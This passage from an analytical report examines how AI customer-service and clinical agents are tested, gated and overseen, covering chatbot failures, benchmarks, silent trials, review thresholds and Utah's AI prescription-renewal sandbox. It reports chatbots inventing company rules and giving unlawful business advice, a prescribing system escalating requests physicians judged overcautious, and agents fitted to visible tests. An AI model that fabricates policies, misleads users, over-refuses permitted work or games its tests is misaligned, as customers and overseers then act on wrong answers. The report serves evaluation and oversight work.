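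The Princeton group's 2026 submission cites the case as establishing that organisations are legally responsible for their agents' outputs. That is too strong, since the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The case is also weak evidence about language models, because Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT came out and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The case does show how a wrong answer can go unnoticed. Moffatt had no reason to contact support again until he applied for his money, so a company that counted repeat inquiries would at first have recorded his conversation as a success.

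In April 2025, a support bot for Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, invented a company rule. Some users had found that switching computers logged them out. One of them emailed support, and the bot, under the name "Sam", replied that the company allowed only one device per subscription. The user posted the answer on Reddit, where others said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised, traced the logouts to a change meant to improve security, and said that Cursor would label AI replies to support emails.

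Labels tell customers that they are dealing with a bot, but they don't stop it from inventing a policy. Requiring the bot to quote the company's published terms would have worked better here, because no page contained the one-device rule. In Air Canada's case, the correct page existed and the answer linked to it, so someone would also have to check that the answer matched the page.

### New York City's business chatbot

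In October 2023 New York City announced a chatbot to help business owners understand its rules. The city also planned to develop a framework for evaluating AI tools, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), but it made the chatbot public before that framework existed.

Reporters from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's AI chatbot in early 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the bot told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It also said shops could refuse cash, which the city had banned in 2020, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. Owners who followed this advice would have broken the law, and workers would have lost tips.

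City officials knew about the danger. The Markup (2024) obtained a recording of a panel at which Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, brought up Air Canada's chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government." A contractor on the same panel recalled that Kim's team had asked "How do we get to yes?" in every conversation.

Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported for the Associated Press that Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the bot and that the city kept it online. Officials strengthened the disclaimer, advising users to "always double-check" the answers and not to treat them as legal advice (THE CITY, 2024). Owners who follow this advice have to look up every rule themselves, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save them. The city also improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would accept.

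A year later, in March 2025, the city extended the chatbot from business rules to city services in general, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). In December 2025, the auditors found that the bot was still in beta testing and still did not give consistently accurate answers. The city expanded the bot's role after the public had seen its errors, so over-optimism based on a good demonstration can't fully explain the decision.

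The bot was offline by February 4, 2026, more than two years after its launch. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings, and a member of his transition team had read the reporting. Mamdani called the bot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city wrote on its web page that the "beta test has ended".

Rabanser and colleagues use the chatbot as an example of a failure that reliability testing could have caught. They say that ten journalists asked it the same question and got differing wrong answers, and that a test of outcome consistency would have exposed this. But that metric counts repeated failure as consistency, so ten wrong answers would get a perfect score even if they all differed. A simpler test would have caught the failure if someone who knew the city's laws had asked the questions that owners ask most and marked the answers.

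### What a simulated customer reveals

τ-bench, the customer-service test that the reliability group used, comes from the software company Sierra. A test goes like this:

1. A language model plays the customer. It has private instructions, for instance to ask for a refund and to mention the booking number only when asked.
2. The agent receives the company's written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. It has to find out what the customer wants, and refuse if the policy forbids it.
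3. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. For some tasks it also checks that the agent gave the customer certain information.

The third step makes the test easy to repeat because nobody has to read the conversation, but it can miss wrong answers. Air Canada's chatbot and Cursor's "Sam" misstated rules without changing any database. An agent that made the same mistakes could pass unless the task's author had listed the correct rule among the required information. A company whose bot mainly answers questions needs a test that grades those answers.

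Rabanser and colleagues checked more than whether the agent passed. They had an AI judge read the whole conversation for violations of four constraints. The agent must not make unauthorised changes, must charge or refund the right amount, must verify the customer's identity, and must follow the policy even when a customer tries to manipulate it. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The newest models had the fewest violations, and severe violations were rare.

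A single safety score would hide the difference between frequent minor violations and rare serious ones. The group multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, counting a minor violation as 0.25 and a serious one as 1, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, the same as one that commits a serious violation in 2.5%. A shop might accept the first agent and reject the second, so it needs to see both the violation rate and the average severity.

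The answer key needs checking too, because an agent that solves a task correctly and is sure of it looks overconfident if the key is wrong. On the airline tasks that other researchers had found to be sound, nearly all the agents looked better calibrated than on the full set.

Sometimes the test reveals a gap in the policy. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4.5 had helped a simulated customer whose cheap ticket didn't allow changes to the flight. The rules did allow a change of cabin, so the model upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. The benchmark counted this as a failure. A real airline might welcome this workaround or object to it, and would do well to decide which before letting an agent serve customers.

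Scores have risen fast on some versions of the benchmark. In 2024 GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. It solved fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks in all eight attempts. In June 2025 Sierra's τ²-bench added telephone support tasks, in which the customer also has to act, for example by switching off a phone's flight mode. GPT-4.1 completed 34% of those tasks, and by December OpenAI was reporting 98.7% for GPT-5.2.

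Sierra's τ-Knowledge, from March 2026, makes the test harder in another way by putting the agent in a bank with about 700 policy documents. The best model solved only around a quarter of the tasks, though later models have probably improved on this. A bank that had chosen its agent based on the telephone score would have badly overestimated how well it could handle a large set of rules.

Even if 98.7% of Klarna's 2.3 million conversations a month went right, about 30,000 customers would still get a wrong answer or a wrong payment. Whether that is too many depends on how serious the mistakes are and how many the human agents would have made.

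### AI that helps human agents

The best evidence of benefits comes from AI that suggests replies to human agents. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a business-software company that introduced such a tool in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it. The tool, based on an early version of GPT-3, monitored each chat and proposed responses, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

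Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced gained the most, and the quality of their work improved. The best agents became only slightly faster, and their quality fell a little. Agents who had used the tool kept some of their gains during outages, so they seemed to have learned from its suggestions. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often.

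These results support giving the tool to new staff. They don't show what would happen if the company removed the staff, because the researchers measured the tool together with people who could reject its bad suggestions. The decline among the best staff suggests that even a tool that only assists people should be checked against how well they work without it.

The evidence on full automation is more limited. In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), Kung-Hsiang Huang and colleagues at Salesforce tested AI agents working alone on simulated sales and service tasks. The leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when the request contained everything they needed, and about 35% when they had to ask for missing details. The models are now old, and a simulation can't show whether customers would have been better off with a person. Klarna's figures come from real customers, but they compare results before and after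 the bot was introduced, so they can't separate its effect from other changes. A company could measure that effect by randomly assigning incoming customers to the bot or a person, then checking some weeks later whether each problem was really solved.

### How quickly the errors come back

The cases here are mixed evidence on whether customer service corrects its mistakes faster than medicine does. It should, since customers complain and nobody has to wait for a disease to develop.

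| Case | Who raised the problem | Time until a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Users comparing notes online | Days |
| Commonwealth Bank | Staff and their union | About a month after the announcement |
| Air Canada | One customer | 15 months from the answer to the ruling |
| New York City | Journalists | 22 months from their report to the shutdown |

Cursor's customers could see that they had been logged out, talk to one another, and cancel the same day. Commonwealth Bank's staff knew how many calls they were taking. New York's business owners could not switch to another city government. A waiter whose employer kept part of the tips would not have known that a chatbot had approved it.

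Low stakes also make errors easier to ignore. Few people would spend over a year pursuing C$650, as Moffatt did, and fewer would do it for C$30. If a bot wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds a month and 1 customer in 20 complains, the company sees 50 complaints, and the other 950 refusals look like savings. Errors in court filings are more likely to be caught, because the other side's lawyers have a reason to look up every citation, as Avianca's did.

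Errors in the customer's favour are even less likely to produce a complaint. Someone who receives a refund twice may say nothing, so a company that relies on complaints will hear mostly about the refunds its bot refused. But the company has a record of every chat and payment, so an employee can check a random sample against the policy instead of waiting for complaints.

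## How to validate a system for one task and set the checking it needs

Checking past chats reveals errors only after customers have suffered them. **Task-specific validation** means testing a system on the task, users and setting in which it will work, before anyone depends on it. Suppose an online shop receives 2,000 refund claims a month by email and wants an AI agent to decide them. It could proceed in this order:

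1. Define the task and what counts as a correct decision, and set a target.
2. Collect a representative sample of claims.
3. Run the agent on them without letting it affect any customer.
4. Use some of the claims to choose an oversight policy, the rule for which decisions a person checks.
5. Freeze the agent and the policy.
6. Test the two together on claims that nobody has used yet.

If the shop refuses to let the agent decide real claims until it passes the last test, it has a deployment gate.

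### Defining success and finding representative cases

"Handles refunds well" is too vague to test. The shop could count a decision as correct if the agent pays the right amount to the right person, follows the refund policy and tells the customer nothing false. Two employees can judge each claim separately, and a manager can settle their disagreements. If the two disagree on a tenth of the claims, the policy is probably unclear, and the shop should clarify it before evaluating the agent.

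A natural target is the shop's current accuracy. If its staff get 90% of claims right, the agent and its reviewers should together get at least 90% right, and more if the agent's errors would be harder to undo. The shop should write the target down before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick one that the agent has already met.

The simplest way to get representative claims is to draw them at random from several recent months, keeping any that are incomplete or confusing. *Read and Ignore* (2026), which tested agents in simulated public services, cautions that an agent's good behaviour when it has plenty of records doesn't show how it will behave when it has few. Rare kinds of claim need extra cases. The shop can add another 100 foreign claims, for example, as long as it weights foreign claims by their real share of all claims when it calculates the overall success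 rate. The clinic would likewise need extra cases of visits with an interpreter.

Data from real use can still be unrepresentative of the task being validated. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes using de-identified ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new GPT-5-series models would misbehave after release. Most of the experiments left out traffic from ChatGPT's enterprise customers and from software that other companies build on the models. Even excellent forecasts for ordinary ChatGPT users could therefore be of little help in predicting how a shop's refund agent would behave on the same model.

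### Silent trials

In a **silent trial**, an AI system runs on real cases as they arrive, but the people handling those cases can't see its output. Researchers later compare the output with what happened.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had an obstruction that would need surgery. Its discrimination score was 0.90 on images held back from the original collection, but 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial of 523 kidneys scanned in late 2020. The model classified all 523 as obstructed, although 387 were not.

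The team first suspected differences between the patients, since the new ones were younger and more of their obstructions were on the right side. Adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main problem was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85. Testing more images from the original collection would not have revealed this problem.

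The team had used the first silent trial to repair the model, so it needed new patients to test the repair. It retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the model scored 0.91. The model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others.

Silent trials vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 of them, published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the system's outputs against the clinical facts on site. No formal guidelines exist for running a silent trial. In the shop, a common shortcut would be to compare the agent's decisions with those the staff made at the time, but this would mark the agent wrong in some cases where the staff had made the mistake. The two employees' careful judgements are a better standard for comparison.

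A silent trial also can't show whether employees will over-rely on the agent's decisions or how customers will respond to its replies, because neither group sees the output. For agents that hold conversations, *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) proposes testing changes with simulated customers before a live trial exposes real ones to them. This is an easy way to reject bad agents but weaker grounds for approving one, since simulated patients did better with medical chatbots than real people did. A short pilot in which an employee approves every reply before it is sent would provide some of the missing evidence about how real people react, and would also show how well employees catch mistakes.

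### Choosing which decisions people check

After the silent trial, the shop knows each claim's correct outcome, the agent's decision and the agent's stated confidence. The simplest oversight policy is a threshold, where the shop accepts decisions above a certain confidence and sends the rest to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, give a method for choosing the threshold and testing the result. They work mostly at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in evaluation. Their method, READY (for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), treats the agent and its reviewers as one system with reliability

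$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

Here *c* is the share of cases the policy accepts without review, *a* is the agent's accuracy on that share, and *h* is the success rate of human review on the rest.

Suppose two agents each get 80% of claims right on their own. For each agent, the shop sends the 30% of claims answered with the lowest confidence to reviewers, who get 95% of those right.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
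|---|---|---|
| Right on all claims, without review | 80% | 80% |
| Share that people review | 30% | 30% |
| Accuracy on accepted claims | 92% | 80% |
| Reliability with review | 92.9% | 84.5% |

The agents would tie on a leaderboard that ranked them by accuracy, but only A's confidence helps identify errors. A was right on only 52% of the claims that went to reviewers, so they had many errors to fix. B's reviewers might as well have received a random 30%. To match A's 92.9%, the shop would have to review 86% of B's decisions.

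If reviewers approve everything they see, their success rate in the formula is the agent's own accuracy on those claims, or 52% for A. Reliability then drops back to 80%, though the shop still pays people to look at 600 claims a month.

READY picks the cheapest policy that meets the target, which is the one with the fewest reviews if every review costs the same. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also limits the share of cases sent for review to what reviewers have time for. With that limit, the clinic with the note-taker would not have planned 20 hours of checking for 50 hours' worth of notes. The policy can also use criteria other than confidence. For example, the shop could send every claim above $500 to a person, however confident the agent is. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which of an agent's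 decisions need review before they take effect, which need it afterwards, and which need none.

Accurate reviewers can keep *R* high even when many unreviewed decisions are wrong. If the shop sent 60% of B's claims to reviewers who got 99% of them right, *R* would be 91.4%, although one in five unreviewed decisions would be wrong. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead limits the error rate among cases a system decides automatically. A company can require both a minimum *R* and a limit on this error rate, and probably should when the people harmed by an unreviewed error are unlikely to complain.

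### Freezing the policy and clearing the target

If the shop tries 20 thresholds on the same claims and keeps the best one, it should expect a worse result on new claims, because the best threshold partly reflects accidents of the set it was chosen on. So the shop keeps the threshold, the model and its instructions unchanged and tests them on claims it didn't use to make that choice. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes that a system doesn't qualify if no threshold meets the requirements, and that nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. The shop can improve a failed agent and test it again, but it then needs another set of unused claims.

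Suppose the agent and its reviewers get 93% of the test claims right and the target is 90%. Whether that is enough depends on the number of claims, because a system below the target can get lucky on a small sample. The usual safeguard is a 95% lower confidence bound, which is the true success rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. The bound is just under 91% for 465 claims right out of 500, which supports the target, but only about 87% for 93 right out of 100. At an observed 93%, the shop needs about 300 claims for the bound to exceed 90%.

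Requiring the bound to clear the target protects customers, but a small test will then usually reject a system that is only slightly better than the company needs. If the true success rate is 93%, a test with 100 claims will approve the system only about one time in six, because it allows no more than 4 errors. A test with 500 claims will approve it about three times in four.

### Sixteen systems and 750 clinical audits

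Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on CliniCARE-Bench, the test of medical reasoning over health records. In a typical case, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, gives one of four verdicts (yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous), and states its confidence. The researchers ran 16 systems on 750 cases. They used a random half of the cases to choose each system's threshold and kept the other half for the final test. The target was 76%.

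| System | Accuracy alone | Share reviewed | Reliability with review | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review to qualify because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. At $20 per review, the extra reviews would add about $1.90 to the average cost of a case. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was essentially unrelated to how well confidence predicted mistakes.

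GLM-5.2 was among the most accurate systems and scored just above the target, but its lower bound was well below it, so it failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different levels of confidence, which left few thresholds to choose from, and it qualified only by sending every case for review. The researchers had chosen thresholds that reached 81% on the first half of the cases, five points above the target, to allow for luck in that half. In a comparison across many targets, 95% of the policies chosen with this margin qualified, compared with 46% without it.

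The results support READY's main argument that accuracy alone doesn't determine how much checking a system needs, but they don't show that these agents are ready for hospitals. A 76% accuracy target allows nearly a quarter of verdicts to be wrong and is only a few points above what the systems achieved alone. At an 85% target, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person.

The researchers also didn't use real human reviewers. They assumed that people would get 90% of the reviewed cases right, whichever cases a policy sent them, though the cases that an agent is unsure of may be harder for people too. When they lowered this to 80%, nine of the 16 systems could meet the 76% target only by sending every case to review. READY does report how accurate reviewers must be for each policy to qualify, which is 68% for Claude Sonnet 5's policy and 81% for GPT-5.4's.

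Those two systems are also less closely matched than they look. Their accuracy was nearly equal on the half of the cases used to set the thresholds. On the other half, the published results for each verdict imply an overall accuracy of about 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 69% for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 5's higher final reliability therefore probably comes partly from being right more often, not just from better detection of its likely errors.

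The definition of success mattered even more. About 22% of all runs contained a serious procedural fault, such as missing a required step, though some of these runs still reached the correct verdict. When the researchers counted them all as failures, the share of cases that needed review rose from 53% to 70%, averaged across all the targets they tried.

### Clustered cases and rare disasters

The lower bound assumes that every test case provides separate evidence. Suppose the shop's 500 claims concern 100 products, five claims each, and the agent treats all claims about a product alike. If it misreads the kettle's warranty, it gets all five kettle claims wrong. The test then contains only 100 independent observations. With 93% right, the bound is 87% again, and the result no longer supports the target. In reality the claims would be partly independent, so the bound would be between 87% and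 91%. To estimate it, the shop can repeatedly draw whole products at random from its results and see how much the success rate varies. A clinic would do the same with patients or doctors.

A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. READY allows an extra limit on harm, such as a cap on the average loss in the worst 1% of cases (the conditional value at risk). But in a test of 500 claims, the worst 1% is five claims, so a single bad payment could decide the result. When so few cases are informative, Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting insufficient evidence instead of loosening the limit.

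Under the rule for flawless runs, the shop would need about 3,000 claims without a disaster to show that disasters happen in fewer than one in 1,000 claims. Preventing the dangerous action is usually easier. If the payment system blocks any refund above $500 without an employee's approval, the shop can test that limit as ordinary software instead of estimating how often the agent would break it. This works for large payments but not for a clinical note, where a single wrong word can be disastrous.

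### Asking the same question ten times

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes a test that takes less work and needs no access to a model's internals. The tester asks the system each question ten times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and ranks the groups by size. A person then checks the top-ranked answer to each of 50 to 100 randomly chosen questions. The "reliability level" is the number of correct top answers divided by one more than the number of questions. GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% on school maths problems, and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 66.5% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

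**Conformal prediction** uses a batch of checked cases to work out how many candidate answers a system must list to include a right one as often as the user requires. Suppose that in 99 checked questions, the right answer ranked first in 90, second in 6 and lower in 3. For a 95% target, the method takes the 95th-best of these ranks, which is second place, so the system should list its top two answers. The list will then contain a right answer at least 95% of the time for new questions of the same kind. The reliability level is the highest percentage for which one answer is enough, which is 90% here.

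This guarantee holds however the system makes mistakes, but only on average over all the batches of questions the tester might have drawn. With 93 right answers out of 100, the reliability level is 93/101, or 92.1%, while the lower bound is about 87%. A shop with a 90% target would approve the system if it used the reliability level and reject it if it used the lower bound. The lower bound is the better basis for deciding whether to deploy, because the shop has only one batch.

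A list can't help when the system never produces the right answer. In Mouzouni's experiments with GPT-4.1, the lists were supposed to contain a right answer 90% of the time. They met that target on two of the five benchmarks but reached only 84%, 79% and 71% on the others. Mouzouni attributes the shortfall to questions that the model got wrong on every attempt, and a user wouldn't know in advance which questions those were.

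A system's answers can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the refund agent applies the same rule to a certain kind of claim 70% of the time. If the shop runs it 11 times and takes the majority answer, it gets that rule 92% of the time, whether the rule is right or wrong. If the rule is wrong, more runs make the error look more certain. Mouzouni's method has a person check a sample, so that consistent errors lower the score. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) likewise treats agreement among different models as a signal to be calibrated against actual correctness.

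The certificate also applies only to the procedure that was tested. If a shop certifies the most common of ten answers but sends customers the first answer it gets, the certificate doesn't cover the answers customers receive. An agent can't issue a refund ten times to find the most common amount, so the repeated runs have to happen in a copy of the payment system.

The two methods could work together. READY accepts any signal that ranks cases by risk, so the shop could send claims to reviewers when the agent's repeated answers disagree, instead of when its stated confidence is low. The shop could use its first set of cases to find out which signal better predicts errors in refund claims.

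### Testing again after a change

Like a count of flawless runs, a test result covers only the system as it was. The documents that an agent consults can change as well as its model and prompt, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out. How much work a change requires depends on what changed:

| What changed | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| The target, or the cost of a review | Recalculate from the saved results |
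| The definition of a correct decision | Grade the saved decisions again, if the records contain enough detail |
| The model, prompt, tools or kind of cases | Run the system again and repeat the whole test |

Chatrath and colleagues sort the cases in roughly this way. The last row applies even to a small edit to a prompt. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) of Fiverr Labs warns that such edits often fix one behaviour and silently break another. Rehan had one AI program write tests for four business agents and another revise each agent's prompt until the agent passed. Hidden tests then measured whether the agents behaved as intended or had only been fitted to the tests used for revision.

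The first versions of the agents that passed every visible test also passed 97% of the hidden ones. Rehan then changed the requirements, for instance by adding a tool or tightening a policy. The revised agents that passed every visible test scored only 78% on the hidden tests, though they still passed 97% of the tests for old behaviour that was supposed to stay the same. So most of the failures involved the new requirements, and a company that only reran its old tests would have missed them.

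Rerunning the old cases is still a useful first step, because a new version that fails them can be rejected without further testing. If it passes, the company needs to test it on fresh cases before claiming a success rate, particularly if engineers have been adjusting the prompt to fix failures on the old ones. If the provider lets customers stay on a fixed model version, the company can do so and choose when to run the next test.

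### Drift, tired reviewers and the cost of cases

The shop's claims will change even if it leaves the agent as it is, because it will sell new products and fraudsters will learn which claims the agent accepts. A small monthly audit of accepted decisions can catch a large decline in accuracy. In a random sample of 50 decisions by agent A, the shop would expect about 4 errors at the original 92% accuracy, 5 at 90% and 10 at 80%. It couldn't tell the drop to 90% from chance variation. Little is known about how well organisations monitor their systems. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI after deployment, found many calls for clear ownership and rules for retiring models, but limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire them in practice.

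Reviewers also change, and may be more careful during a test than months later. For agent A to reach 90%, its reviewers must get at least 85% of their claims right. The shop can keep checking this with planted claims, counting both the errors reviewers approve and the correct decisions they change to wrong ones. If their success rate drops below 85%, the system falls below 90% and the shop's approval no longer holds, even though the agent hasn't changed.

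The largest obstacle for many organisations will be the time it takes to prepare good test cases. If the shop uses 500 claims to choose the policy and 500 to test it, and two employees spend six minutes each on every claim, the work takes 200 hours. Agent A would then decide 1,400 claims a month without review, which saves 140 hours a month, so the shop would recover the time in about six weeks. A shop with 100 claims a month would save 7 hours a month. It would need ten months to collect the cases and more than two years of use to recover the 200 hours, and the provider would probably have replaced the model by then.

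Small organisations could share the cost of a large test if their tasks are similar enough. Each could then run a short silent trial to catch local problems like the hospital's image format. A shop with 100 claims a month may also reasonably let the agent draft the decisions and have an employee check every one.

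## Who enforces deployment gates, and whether they hold

An online shop that writes its own deployment gate can waive it when the results are disappointing. For work that could injure people, a regulator may control the gate instead. Utah has been trying this since January 2026 with Doctronic, a New York company whose AI program renews prescriptions. The law reserves that task for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for up to 12 months while it gathers evidence. Regulators call this arrangement a **regulatory sandbox**.

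A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle, and answers the chatbot's questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The chatbot looks up her prescriptions in a national pharmacy database. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

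### Three phases and 192 drugs

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every AI decision before the prescription goes to a pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the prescription goes out first and physicians review every decision afterwards.
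3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that the threshold of 250 applied to each drug class, but the agreement as signed applied it to all patients together. Utah later changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to Phase Two after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

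The original list had 192 drugs in nine classes. If those classes are the groups, and physicians find no errors at all, the rule for flawless runs gives these upper limits on the error rate:

| | Original rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed before Phase Two | 250 patients in total | 250 prescriptions per group |
| 95% upper limit | 1.2% for all renewals together | 1.2% for each group |
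| Average number of cases per drug | About 1 | About 12 |
| 95% upper limit for a drug with that many cases | 95% | 22% |

Under the original rule, a run of good decisions about allergy pills and cholesterol drugs could have opened Phase Two for blood thinners. The current rule prevents that, but it still provides little evidence about individual drugs, and a rarely used one might not come up at all. Physicians can fill some of the gap with their knowledge of pharmacology, since evidence about one blood-pressure drug often applies to a similar one. The current rule also counts prescriptions instead of patients, so someone who takes three heart drugs counts three times, even though her three cases provide less evidence than three separate patients would.

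The agreement's bigger weakness is that it lists rates to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, without setting a minimum for any of them. The office's FAQ describes a numeric agreement rate as the usual condition for lighter monitoring, but the signed Doctronic agreement doesn't contain one. With a target fixed before testing, like those used in READY, both sides would have known which results would keep the program in Phase One. Without one, the office has to decide after seeing the results, while a company waits for the answer.

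### The first five months

Utah published results for the first five months in May. The percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Out of 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | Agreed (91% of these) | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a lab result | 6 |
| Escalate to a physician (28%) | Agreed (69% of these) | 19 |
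| Escalate | Thought the AI overcautious | 9 |

A 97% figure also circulates, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* traces both numbers to the state's data sheet. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The second physician therefore approved about two-thirds of the renewals the first had questioned. The 91% of cases that the first physician approved got no second review, so the extra review could only raise the AI's score. The 91% figure is the fairer measure of how often one physician agrees with the program.

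Disagreement between doctors explains part of the remaining 9%. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the disputed cases generally carried mild risks. These results are encouraging, but agreement between doctors doesn't guarantee that they are right.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about dizziness, a physician who read its notes might have had no reason to object. The sample was also small. For these reasons, the American College of Physicians (2026) was right to argue in June that agreement rates alone don't establish that such a system is safe to work independently.

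Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after seeing how often it had been overcautious. The 91% would not apply to the tuned version. If it approved a random half of the requests that the current version escalates, physicians would agree with only about 81% of its renewals. A well-tuned version would choose better than at random, but somebody would have to test it to find out how much.

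### The medical board's objection

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the programme in a statement signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, and that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician still approved every renewal, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it failed to meet safety benchmarks. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory. The board's physicians, who have the most direct responsibility for medical standards in Utah, could therefore object to the pilot but not stop it.

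A physician approves every renewal in Phase One only, so a suspension during that phase would protect few patients from the AI's mistakes. The board's objection is stronger for the later phases. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

Officials tightened the programme that spring. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, which has since come off the list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, it proposed referring cases with any sign of bleeding to a physician and having patients see a physician after about 90 days. It also criticised Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of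 fees, whichever was greater.

Utah commissioned an independent evaluation of its AI prescription-renewal program later than it should have. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that evidence from before the launch was limited and that nobody planned an independent evaluation. By the summer the state had commissioned one, which will include checking the data that Doctronic reports. An earlier third-party report to the state on attempts to misuse the program had identified possible weaknesses, but officials judged that ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and it had no robust evidence of benefits either.

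Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in Phase One. This shows that the company couldn't advance on a schedule, but it is weak evidence that the gate was strict, because some groups of drugs may not have reached 250 prescriptions. A better test would be a group that had enough prescriptions but poor results, so that the office had to say no.

Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertised the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". A patient could easily mistake the state's permission to test the program for proof that it works, though the office states that participation in the sandbox is not an endorsement.

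### From refills to first prescriptions

Utah has since let in more companies. Legion Health renews psychiatric drugs for stable patients. August AI will handle routine refills and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy, but neither had started by early October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). That month the state announced a pilot by Nolla Health, whose app examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes creams and other topical drugs for acne.

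Nolla's program makes a harder decision than Doctronic's. A renewal follows a diagnosis that a clinician has already made, whereas Nolla's program has to decide whether a rash is acne in the first place. If Utah had approved it because the refills went well, that would have been scope expansion of the kind described earlier. On paper, at least, each pilot has its own gate:

| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Review of every case afterwards | Later review |
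|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, refills | 250 prescriptions per group | Next 1,000 patients, under the signed agreement | 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health, psychiatric refills | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health, acne | 100 patients | 500 patients | Weekly sample |

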